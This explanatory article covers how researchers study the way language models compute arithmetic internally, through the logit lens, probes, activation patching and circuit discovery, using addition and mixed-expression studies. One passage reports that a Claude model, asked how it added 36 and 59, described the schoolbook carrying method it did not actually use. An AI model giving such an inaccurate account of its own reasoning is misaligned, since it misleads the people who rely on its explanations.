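# How large language models compute mixed arithmetic without writing out the steps

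## The question and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It contains no calculator, but given "3 + (6 − 2) =", it can immediately continue with "7", and it often solves harder problems too, such as (523 − 54) + 172 = 641. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, try to find out how models do this.

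A mixed expression has two or more operations. In 3 + (6 − 2), the 4 inside the brackets is an intermediate result. A model gives a direct answer if it writes 7 straight after the question. If it first writes out working, such as "6 − 2 = 4, so 3 + 4 = 7", researchers call that working a chain of thought. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as producing a series of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on them. The reasoning is explicit if the steps appear as text and implicit if they stay in the network's internal states. This definition assumes that a direct answer has steps behind it, which is an open question for arithmetic.

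### Ways to get to 7

The model could be recalling the answer, since its training text contains a lot of simple arithmetic and may include this exact line. Recall would cover only some problems of this kind, though. There are 900 × 900 × 900, or 729 million, expressions of the form (a − b) + c with three-digit numbers, and a model is unlikely to have seen more than a small fraction of them. Looser shortcuts are a more serious concern. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe models that treat the operations in an arithmetic problem as if their order made no difference. This works on problems built from a fixed template but fails when the premises appear in a different order.

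Or the model could work out (6 − 2) as soon as it has read the bracket, keep the 4, and add it to the 3 later. The 4 would then appear at one of the earlier tokens. (Tokens are the pieces into which a model cuts its text; here each number and symbol can count as one.) At the "6" there is nothing to subtract yet. At the "2" both numbers are available, but the bracket might still go on with "× 5", so the value is certain only at the ")".

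The model might also move the 3, the 6 and the 2 to the last token, "=", and do all the arithmetic there. It could do this in two ways. A middle layer could subtract 2 from 6, and a later layer could add the resulting 4 to the 3. Or the network could add 3 and 6 and subtract 2 in a single step, reaching 7 without ever computing the 4.

A model could combine these methods. It could recall that 6 − 2 is 4 and calculate the rest, or recall small sums and calculate large ones.

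"Step by step" therefore has two meanings. The steps can follow each other across token positions, with the 4 ready at the ")" before the model gets to the "=", or across layers at a single position. Studies outside arithmetic have found steps across layers. Pan and colleagues review experiments on questions that need two facts in a row, where early layers settle the linking fact and later layers use it. Biran and colleagues found that many wrong answers occurred because the first fact was retrieved in too late a layer, and that they could correct some of them by feeding the state from a later layer back into an earlier one. Models also use shortcuts on such questions, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three when there was no direct association between the subject and the answer.

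### What the network does with the expression

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and only a little of the design matters here. Our expression makes eight tokens: 3, +, (, 6, −, 2, ) and =. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and sends it up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every token position keeps its own vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

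state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands this sum to show that the state at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This is why researchers can talk about the contribution of a single component.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all of them vectors smaller than the state. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can access, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted values to the current state. A head at the "=" that puts nearly all its weight on the "6" copies information about the 6 to the "=". MLP layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the state by a matrix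 to get a much wider vector, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply by another matrix to return to the original width. So the natural way to compute 6 − 2 is for attention to bring the two numbers to the same position and for an MLP layer to then combine them.

As the introduction for non-experts in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains, attention lets a position read from itself and earlier positions but never from later ones. The state at the "3" therefore can't contain anything about the bracket. The layers also impose an order, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a 4 first appears at the ")" in layer 20. The heads at the "=" can read it in layer 21 at the earliest, and the addition has to fit into the remaining layers. If the model instead writes the 4 as text, the 4 enters the next run at the bottom layer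 and all 32 layers can work on it. Pan and colleagues name depth as the main limit on unwritten reasoning, and cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve inherently serial problems whose required computation grows with the length of the input.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the prediction at the "=" matters for our question.

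### How models split numbers

Models split numbers into tokens in different ways. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number up to 999, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 split numbers into digits. This makes no difference for 3 + (6 − 2), where every number is a single digit, but the three numbers in (523 − 54) + 172 take three tokens in Llama 3 and eight in the other two.

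Llama 3 has to produce the complete 641 in a single prediction at the "=". Qwen2.5 only has to produce the "6" there. It then runs again with the 6 added to the text to get the 4, and once more to get the 1. Getting the 6 still requires a carry, because the hundreds digits of 469 and 172 add up to only 5, and the other 1 comes from 69 + 72 = 141. In the input, 523 takes up one position for Llama 3 but three for Qwen2.5, which has to combine them.

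The splitting also affects which intermediate results a researcher can detect. Llama 3 has a token for the intermediate result 469, so a method that translates internal states into tokens could find it. In Qwen2.5, the same method could at best find a "4", which might just as well come from the 54 in the question. If an experiment finds an intermediate result in only one of these models, the reason may be a difference in how they split numbers into tokens rather than in how they do the arithmetic.

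### Readable, computed, used

Three claims about the 4 are easy to confuse. The 4 is readable if somebody can recover it from one of the model's states. It is computed if some part of the network has combined the 6 and the 2 into a 4, rather than keeping both numbers separate. It is used if the answer depends on it. None of these guarantees the next. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. Pan and colleagues report such a case, in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the linking fact in two-fact questions but often failed to apply it.

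The logit lens is the easiest way to read a state. It takes the state at the "=" after, say, layer 18, skips the remaining layers, and passes the state straight through the output matrix as if the model had finished, which gives a ranking of tokens. The same can be done for every layer. If the top token were noise at first, then "4" for a few layers, then "7", this would look like a subtraction followed by an addition.

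The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to the states of lower layers. This can mislead, because the matrix fits the states of the top layer, and lower layers may store the same information in another form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to bring out plausible predictions in several models. In two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. If the question were 4 + (6 − 2), a "4" in the lens would therefore not show that the model had computed 6 − 2, because 4 is also in the input. A missing "4" would prove little either, since information that later layers need doesn't have to show as a top-ranked token.

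Belrose and colleagues address this with the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. It gives far better predictions, but it may be the wrong tool here, because the final output is 7 and the correction is trained to produce the 7 early. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation even more than the plain version does. They rate the newer Jacobian lens higher on this point. It estimates how a state would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over many prompts. Its readings are most informative in the middle of the network, roughly from 38% to 92% of the depth in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

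A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a value from a model's internal state, and it doesn't depend on the output matrix. To look for b − c in expressions of the form a + (b − c), a researcher runs thousands of these expressions through the model, saves the state at the same position and layer each time, and trains the probe on the saved states. If the probe predicts b − c well on expressions it hasn't seen, the value is readable at that position and layer.

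However, a probe can be accurate because of what it learned in its own training, rather than what the model represents. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave the probe randomized labels that it could only get right by memorizing. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, which they called selectivity, tended to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones. Most researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but even a simple probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a test on synthetic data in which probes detected a property well above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the model's task. This happened less in models with smaller states, so large language models may be more prone to it.

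Linear probes can mislead in arithmetic because a probe can add or subtract numbers itself. If a model's state holds 6 along one direction and 2 along another, a probe can read out 4 from that state, even though the model may have only copied the two numbers without subtracting them.

Researchers used probes on this problem before large language models existed. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a single state forward, to evaluate nested sums and differences of whole numbers from −10 to 10. The best network was a gated recurrent unit with a state of 15 numbers. They described two procedures it might follow. The recursive procedure evaluates each bracket separately and keeps the outer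 result on a stack, so on 3 + (6 − 2) it stores the 3, computes 4, and then adds them. The cumulative procedure keeps a running total (3, then 9, then 7) and otherwise stores only which signs currently apply, so it never computes the 4. They then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the values each procedure would have at every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy. The fit was poor for right-branching expressions, where the brackets pile up at the end, as in the smallest example, 3 + (6 − 2). They also didn't change the network's states to see how the answer would change, so the result shows only which values can be read from those states.

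### Changing a state and watching the answer

Activation patching makes that change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In our example, we first run the model on 3 + (6 − 1) =, where the answer is 8, and save its states. We then run it on 3 + (6 − 2) =, but replace the state at the ")" in one layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from 7 towards 8, the ")" carries something about the bracket that the model uses. If it stays at 7, the last token must be getting its information from somewhere else, such as directly from the "2". Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the information that decides the answer sits at each stage. It starts at the "2" and ends at the "=", and the question is whether it passes through the ")" on the way. Even if it does, the ")" could hold either the finished value of the bracket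 or just copies of the two numbers.

For the size of the effect, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, give the standard formula:

indirect effect = m(normal run) − m(run with the replaced state)

Here m is any measure of the output, such as the score for 7 minus the score for 8. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretations.

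The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the normal prompt is 3 + (6 − 2) = 7 and the altered prompt is 3 + (8 − 5) = 6. One head brings the first number of the bracket to the "=" and another brings the second. Putting either head's altered output into the normal run breaks the answer, giving 3 + 8 − 2 = 9 for the first head and 3 + 6 − 5 = 4 for the second, so both heads are necessary. Restoring either head's normal output in the altered run gives 4 for the first head and 9 for the second. Neither restores the answer to 7, so neither head appears to contribute to the task. The results are reversed if two heads both deliver the same 6. Restoring either one helps, but breaking either one does nothing because the other still supplies the number. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat breaking as a test of what is necessary and restoring as a test of what is sufficient, and warn that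 neither implies the other.

A patch also shows only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Both 3 + (6 − 1) and 3 + (6 − 2) contain a minus sign, so patching between them can't reveal whatever part of the network recognizes subtraction. Finding that part would require a pair like 3 + (6 − 2) and 3 + (6 + 2).

Ablation, a blunter method, removes a component's output altogether, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether the model still gets to 7. To test whether the model computes the 4 at the ")", one could ablate everything that the layers add at that position. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need what the layers add there. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed output may have done something more general, such as marking the text as arithmetic. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic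 Interpretability* (2023) cites a further objection from Chan and colleagues, that zeros and averages both push the model too far from any state it could actually be in. Using values from another prompt mostly avoids this problem.

A component can also look dispensable when it isn't, because in some models other heads take over when a researcher knocks out the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so knocking out the original head showed less than a third of its real effect.

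With enough patches and ablations, researchers can try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest. In arithmetic, they have done this for sums of just two numbers.

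## Arithmetic with two numbers

To compute a sum such as 187 + 67, the model only has to bring the two numbers and the plus sign to the last token and turn them into 254, with no brackets or intermediate results to handle. Researchers largely agree on how the numbers reach the last token, but agree less on how the network then adds them.

### From the numbers to the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the computation mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They checked their findings in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. Their questions covered all four operations in six wordings each, from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to "11 + 7 =". The numbers ran from 1 to 300, because GPT-J splits larger ones into several tokens. Even with two solved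 examples at the start of each prompt, GPT-J answered only 67.8% of the questions correctly.

They used activation patching on pairs of questions, such as 25 + 7 = 32 and 20 + 10 = 30, and put the output of one attention or MLP layer at one position from the first run into the second. For this pair, their measure of the shift from 30 towards 32 is:

indirect effect = ½ × [ (P\*(32) − P(32)) / P(32) + (P(30) − P\*(30)) / P\*(30) ]

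P is the probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. If the replacement raises 32 from 1% to 3% and lowers 30 from 60% to 40%, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25. Relative changes can become huge when the starting probability is tiny, but a version of the measure with log probabilities identified the same parts of the network.

The effect was large in the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and in the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. Changing the operation instead of the numbers gave similar results. Stolfo and colleagues therefore proposed that early layers encode the numbers and the operator at their own positions, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and late MLP layers there produce the result.

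To test whether the late MLP layers were only passing the numbers along, the team also patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. These two runs differ in any activation that represents the numbers, but not in one that represents only the answer, 32. When the answers differed, the later half of the MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers in GPT-J (on a logarithmic scale). When the answers were the same, their share fell to 4.4%. The other three models showed a similar drop. The attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same, as expected if they carry the numbers and not the result.

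The late MLP layers also don't seem to be a general place for producing numbers. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to pick a number out of a short story about how many things Paul has, and 4.2% for factual questions such as which country a capital belongs to.

### The heads that fetch the numbers

Stolfo and colleagues treated all the attention in a layer as one block. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024), Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested individual attention heads, mainly in Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 1,024 of them. They took a prompt like "42 plus 34 is equal to" and replaced one head's output with its output on "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They kept the other heads' outputs unchanged, so the test measured each head's direct effect on the answer.

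Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect. Replacing the output of one head in layer 12 lowered the score of the correct answer by 14%. The important heads were mostly in layers 12 to 17. Some attended to the two numbers, others to the plus sign or the word "plus". Knocking out the key heads cut accuracy by around 70%, while knocking out random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. However, the two prompts used for patching contain the same numbers, so patching can only identify heads that behave differently when there is nothing to calculate. It would miss a head that copied the numbers in both cases.

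*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) avoided this problem by patching between prompts with different numbers, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". In Llama-3-8B, six attention heads together with the MLP layers were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour on addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads. Three heads served all four operations, each copying one part of the prompt to the last token: the first number, the operator or the second number.

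They then blocked the attention that could have carried information from earlier tokens into the positions these three heads read from, and the circuit worked as well as before. So the 67 in 187 + 67 reaches the last token without any information about the 187. The model could have started adding at the 67, where both numbers are available, but this evidently isn't necessary. Starting early would be more useful in a mixed expression, where there is more to compute.

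Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve arithmetic by training only the 32 most important heads, which hold about 1% of LLaMA2-7B's parameters. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% after training the whole model on the same data. On AddSub, another set of word problems, full training did slightly better (53.7% versus 50.6%). Full training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 5.5 points, while training the 32 heads did not lower it. This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about how models add. Word problems also test reading, and changing only 1% of the parameters might well preserve other skills regardless of which 1% is changed.

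### A bag of heuristics

Once both numbers are at the last token, the late MLP layers have to turn them into a result. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer at every position and layer of Llama-3-8B. They could read it accurately only at the last token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They then took the MLP layers from there on apart into neurons, the single entries of the wide vector inside each layer. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

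MLP output = activation₁ × v₁ + activation₂ × v₂ + …

Each neuron has a fixed vector v that it adds to the state when it fires, and this vector raises the scores of certain tokens. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of the neurons important for arithmetic for every pair of numbers up to 300, and many showed recognizable patterns. One neuron fires in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of tokens in that range, so it helps the model answer 158 to 226 − 68. Others respond to remainders, to digit patterns such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two identical numbers. The researchers call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

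When the model computes 187 + 67 = 254, a neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both operands do. The tokens it promotes mostly end in 2, so it doesn't directly promote 254. Neurons that respond to a single operand often provide information to later layers instead of promoting an answer. In layer 31, another neuron fires when the sum is in the 250s, and the ten number tokens it raises most are 250 to 259. A different neuron in that layer responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, so it should not fire here.

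The model still has to pick one of the ten numbers in the 250s. Suppose that two more neurons respond to this sum, one that favours results ending in 4 and one that favours even results. If each of the three adds one point to the tokens it favours, the scores are:

| Candidate | Result in the 250s | Ends in 4 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 253 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
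| 256 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model outputs 254 because that number satisfies all of the rules, though no single neuron determines the answer. In the real model many more neurons take part, with unequal weights and some overlap.

To test whether the heuristics matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type and compared sums that the heuristic should cover with sums that it shouldn't. Accuracy on the covered sums fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others. The remaining neurons were often enough to produce the right answer. They also switched off the neurons that should matter for each individual sum. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they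 checked.

Llama-3-8B gets 97% of additions in this range right, but only 84% of multiplications. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, so a lack of applicable heuristics does not explain the errors. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

I would be more careful about the word "heuristic" than about the experiments.

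Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories come from people looking at plots. There are dozens of possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns. One would also expect a network that adds by a single general rule to contain a neuron that fires for sums in the 250s. The label describes when the neuron fires, but not how it gets the information that the sum is in that range.

### Numbers as angles

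Some researchers have proposed that models add using periodic representations of numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that models represent a number as a combination of waves. Slow waves give its rough size, and fast ones give properties such as whether it is even. According to Yan's summary in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models place numbers on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm.

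The idea behind the clock is simple. Picture a dial with ten marks, from 0 to 9, on which every number points to its last digit. Both 187 and 67 point to 7. To add them, start at 7 and turn by another seven marks, which goes past 0 and stops at 4, the last digit of 254. In a network, the position of a number a on the dial can be a pair of values, cos(2πa/10) and sin(2πa/10). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a standard identity gives the new position:

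cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. A dial with two marks would show whether a number is odd or even, and one with a hundred marks would give the last two digits, 54. A helix adds a straight axis along which the numbers increase, so it can represent a number's size as well as its position on a dial.

This account is more compatible with the bag of heuristics than the papers' titles suggest. "Ends in 4" is a pattern with period 10, and "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5" has period 5. In a plot, a neuron that responds to a periodic part of the number's representation would look just like a remainder heuristic, and one that responds to the linear part would look like a range heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons in the first MLP layer of Llama-3-8B that respond to numbers above 100, or to numbers ending in 8, so information about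 size and remainders is available that early.

They object that Zhou and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic, and that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. The main disagreement is about whether the neurons jointly carry out one rule that works for any two numbers, or whether training has produced many separate rules that happen to cover most cases. The errors don't settle this, because weak separate rules and a single rule carried out slightly inaccurately would both give the correct answer too little support on some sums.

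### Rough size and last digit

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The last digit has to be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The estimate then only has to be good enough to choose 95 over 85 and 105. The model can therefore get the tens digit right without carrying a 1.

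However, when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many such explanations, and a model can learn to give one without using that method itself. Its description of a calculation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated, at least when it explains after answering.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann group the Anthropic study with work that found structured, algorithm-like mechanisms, and contrast it with the bag of heuristics. But the two accounts could be compatible, because the path for the last digit and the path for rough size could each consist of many neurons of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe.

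### Following a sum through the layers

Yan trained linear probes on the last token's state in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find when each piece of information becomes readable, using prompts such as "Calculate: 187+67 = ". The "four movements" of the paper's title are stages in which different information becomes readable.

The structure of the expression became readable first. A probe trained on two-digit numbers to classify the first number as larger than, smaller than or equal to the second reached nearly 100% accuracy on four-digit numbers by layer 14. Accuracy for carries began rising around layer 14 and reached nearly 100% at layer 19, and accuracy for the sum followed almost the same course. The separate digits of the sum became reliably readable only in the late layers. The correct token first became the top prediction in the logit lens between layers 23 and 31,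 most often in layer 30.

Yan takes this sequence as support for a "computation-like" process over memorization. The carry result is weak evidence for the schoolbook method, because the probe may be working out the carry itself from the two numbers. Yan says that the probes show only correlation, and leaves patching and ablation to later work. The data may also help explain why the digits appear late. The probes for the sum had 400 examples of each possible answer, while the digit experiment used 1,000 problems in total.

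The timing of the sum is better supported because it agrees with the results of Nikankin and colleagues, whose probes could read the answer from layer 16 onwards in the base version of the same model. A probe can read the sum at layer 19, but the correct token usually doesn't rank first in the logit lens until several layers later.

Baeumel and colleagues mainly used the logit lens, applying it twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which solved 79% of their larger additions and 97% of the smaller ones, with GPT-2 XL, which solved none of the larger and 8% of the smaller. In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, the correct result began to emerge around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums and as early as layer 26 for smaller ones. The numbers from the question appeared as top tokens only after attention. GPT-2 XL showed no such division of labour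 between attention and MLP layers, which gave very similar readings, and neither came close to the result. The numbers did reach its last token, so getting them there is evidently not enough to solve the sum. But the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether the missing division of labour causes the failure.

Baeumel and colleagues found that in 64% of the larger additions, only one of the two numbers ever appeared as the top token after attention. They suggest that the model treats addition like a function, with one number as the visible argument and the other held in a less explicit form that the model gradually transforms into the result. A simpler possibility is that the lens misses the second number. Their patching experiment gives a reason to suspect this, because it showed that the model was using the operator long before the lens detected it. Swapping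 the attention output at layer 14 for one from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%, but the plus sign didn't become the lens's top token until layer 37.

### Adding a third number

Two of these teams also tried mixed expressions. Stolfo and colleagues tested 29 combinations of two operations, with questions such as "What is the sum of 5 and the product of 2 and 3?". GPT-J got fewer than 10% right and Pythia 2.8B got 0.9%. The team then fine-tuned Pythia on 1,000 sets of numbers for each combination, which raised its accuracy to 39.7% on new numbers.

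Before this training, the only late MLP layer that stood out at the last token was the very last one. Afterwards, the middle-to-late layers became active, as they had been for two numbers, and the share of the later half rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. The model seems to have learned to use the same layers for the harder task. But when the two questions in a pair had the same answer, the share was still 13.6%, a much smaller drop than for two numbers. Something other than the final result changed in these layers, perhaps an intermediate result, such as the 6 in 5 + 2 × 3, or just the original numbers. The measure tracks only the final answer, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

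Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B expressions such as 75 + 16 − 48, and it got at most 12% right for any combination of plus and minus. In 62% of cases, the lens showed at most one of the three numbers. The researchers suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last token. That may be true, but the same model often added two numbers correctly when the lens showed only one of them. The lens results therefore support this explanation only if the numbers the lens doesn't show are also missing from the state.

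## Mixed expressions in Qwen2.5-14B: which parts of the model do the work

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B got most mixed expressions wrong, so studying them reveals little about how a model gets them right. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a more capable model, Alibaba's 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to find out whether it evaluates an expression in the order taught at school, starting with the brackets. They began by finding the parts of the network that the answer depends on.

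### The expressions

Li and colleagues define expressions recursively. Every whole number is an expression, and two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷ form another one. The value v of an expression follows the same construction:

v(E + F) = v(E) + v(F)

The other three operations have matching rules, with division always giving a whole number. For the small example from the beginning, v(3 + (6 − 2)) = v(3) + v(6 − 2) = 3 + 4 = 7. This calculation includes the intermediate value 4, but the definition only specifies the right answer, and a model may compute it some other way.

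Most of the experiments use expressions with two operations. Each operation can be one of four, and the brackets can go in two places, (a ∘ b) ∘ c or a ∘ (b ∘ c), which makes 32 forms. Each form has 2,000 random examples, for a total of 64,000 expressions. All the numbers, including the intermediate and final results, lie between 0 and 999.

Because of this limit, the multiplication problems differ from the others in the size of their numbers as well as in the operator. For a × (b × c) to stay below 1,000, at least one of the three numbers must be below 10, whereas the numbers in a sum can all be larger, as in 312 + (245 + 127). If a part of the model responds differently to multiplication and addition, the size of the numbers could partly explain why.

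The prompt contains an instruction to give the value directly and write no other words, followed by an expression such as "(523 - 054) + 172 =". Numbers are padded with leading zeros to three digits, as in 054. Because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, every number then takes up three positions, and each position has the same role in every prompt of the same form.

The team repeated the search for important parts in Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the main text lists the earlier Llama3-8B-Instruct instead) and reported similar patterns. These models were much weaker at the task, though. On a probability measure that rises with accuracy, Qwen2.5 scored between 0.78 and 1.00 depending on the operations, Gemma between 0.53 and 0.65, Phi-4 between 0.26 and 0.50, and Llama between 0.12 and 0.29. A similar pattern in Llama is therefore weak evidence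 of how a model calculates correctly.

### Scoring every connection

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every replacement. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Qwen2.5-14B has far more, and Li and colleagues counted each one separately at every token position and by whether it feeds the query, key or value of an attention head. Testing them one by one would take too long, so they estimated the results of patching using a method that Hanna and colleagues had introduced, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), where an "edge" is a connection.

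The method starts with a clean prompt, such as 3 + (6 − 2) =, and a perturbed one, such as 3 + (6 − 1) =. Li and colleagues made the perturbed prompts by randomly changing numbers or operators. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records, for each connection, how much the sending component's output differs between the two runs. If a head outputs the same vector in both runs, replacing one with the other can't change anything.

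A large difference matters only if the rest of the network is sensitive to it, so the researcher also needs the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the receiving component's input changes slightly. The loss here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those in the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all connections. Multiplying the difference by the gradient estimates how much patching this connection would raise the loss.

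The simplest version of the method, edge attribution patching, takes the gradient at the clean prompt. This fails with the KL divergence. At the clean prompt the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero as well and every connection gets a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by blending the two prompts. It runs the model on several mixtures of their token vectors, going from mostly perturbed to fully clean, and averages the gradients. In words:

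score = change in the sender's output × average sensitivity of the loss to the receiver's input

In symbols, for a connection from component u to component v at token position t:

s(u → v, t) = (z′ᵤ,ₜ − zᵤ,ₜ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ,ₜ, with k running from 1 to m

Here zᵤ,ₜ is the output of u in the clean run, and z′ᵤ,ₜ is its output in the perturbed run. Without subscripts, z and z′ are the token vectors of the two whole prompts. L is the loss, and ∂zᵥ,ₜ refers to the input of v. The number of mixtures is m, and Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

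Suppose the sender outputs a single number z, which is 2 in the clean run and 6 in the perturbed run, and the loss is (z − 2)². Patching would raise the loss from 0 to 16. The gradient at z = 2 is 0, so the simple method estimates an effect of 4 × 0 = 0. EAP-IG with five steps takes the gradient at 5.2, 4.4, 3.6, 2.8 and 2, which gives 6.4, 4.8, 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The average is 3.2, so the estimated effect is 4 × 3.2 = 12.8. This is still below the true effect of 16, but the connection no longer looks irrelevant.

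Hanna and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement. The estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching results on every task. On the agreement task, EAP-IG found a working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, but the simple method did not. None of the tasks required calculation, although one required the model to give a number greater than another.

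### One per cent of the connections

The high-scoring connections count as a circuit only once they have been shown to be enough to produce the model's behavior. In the test Hanna and colleagues describe, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every connection outside the circuit takes its value from the perturbed prompt. If the model still behaves as it did without these replacements, the circuit is faithful.

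In Qwen2.5-14B, the top 1% of connections recovered about 85% of the full model's performance on average. Across pairs of operations, they recovered 84% to 91% of the full model's value on the KL measure, with addition and subtraction at the upper end, and 96% to 99% on the probability measure. So a small part of the network seems to be enough to get the first digit of the answer right, the only digit Qwen2.5 predicts at the last token.

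The 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because Li and colleagues count each connection separately at every token position. Many of those positions belong to the instruction, which is the same in every prompt, so leaving out their connections has almost no effect. The same circuit would probably make up a larger share of a graph that didn't separate positions.

### Where the effects lie

At the positions of the three numbers, the MLP layers affected the answer only up to about layer 30. At the last token, only layers 31 to 37 had a positive effect. The computation therefore seems to shift from the numbers to the last token about two thirds of the way through the network. The scores show that a layer matters at a position but not what it computes there, so they don't show what the model has done with the numbers by then.

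In the first layer, the effect was so strong that it exceeded the colour scale of the team's plots. This fits earlier results. In Llama-3-8B, the first MLP layer adds information about size and remainders to each number, and Hanna and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small often depended on the connection from the input to that model's first MLP layer.

The MLPs in layers 41 to 44 had negative scores at the last token, and so did most of the high-scoring heads after layer 37. Changing one connection in an otherwise clean run can only move the output away from the clean one, so its true effect on the KL divergence is never below zero. The negative scores must therefore come from the blended prompts, in which everything else has changed too, and they don't show that these parts work against the right answer. They may still indicate something real about these layers, such as that they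 make the model less confident, but finding out would require actual patching.

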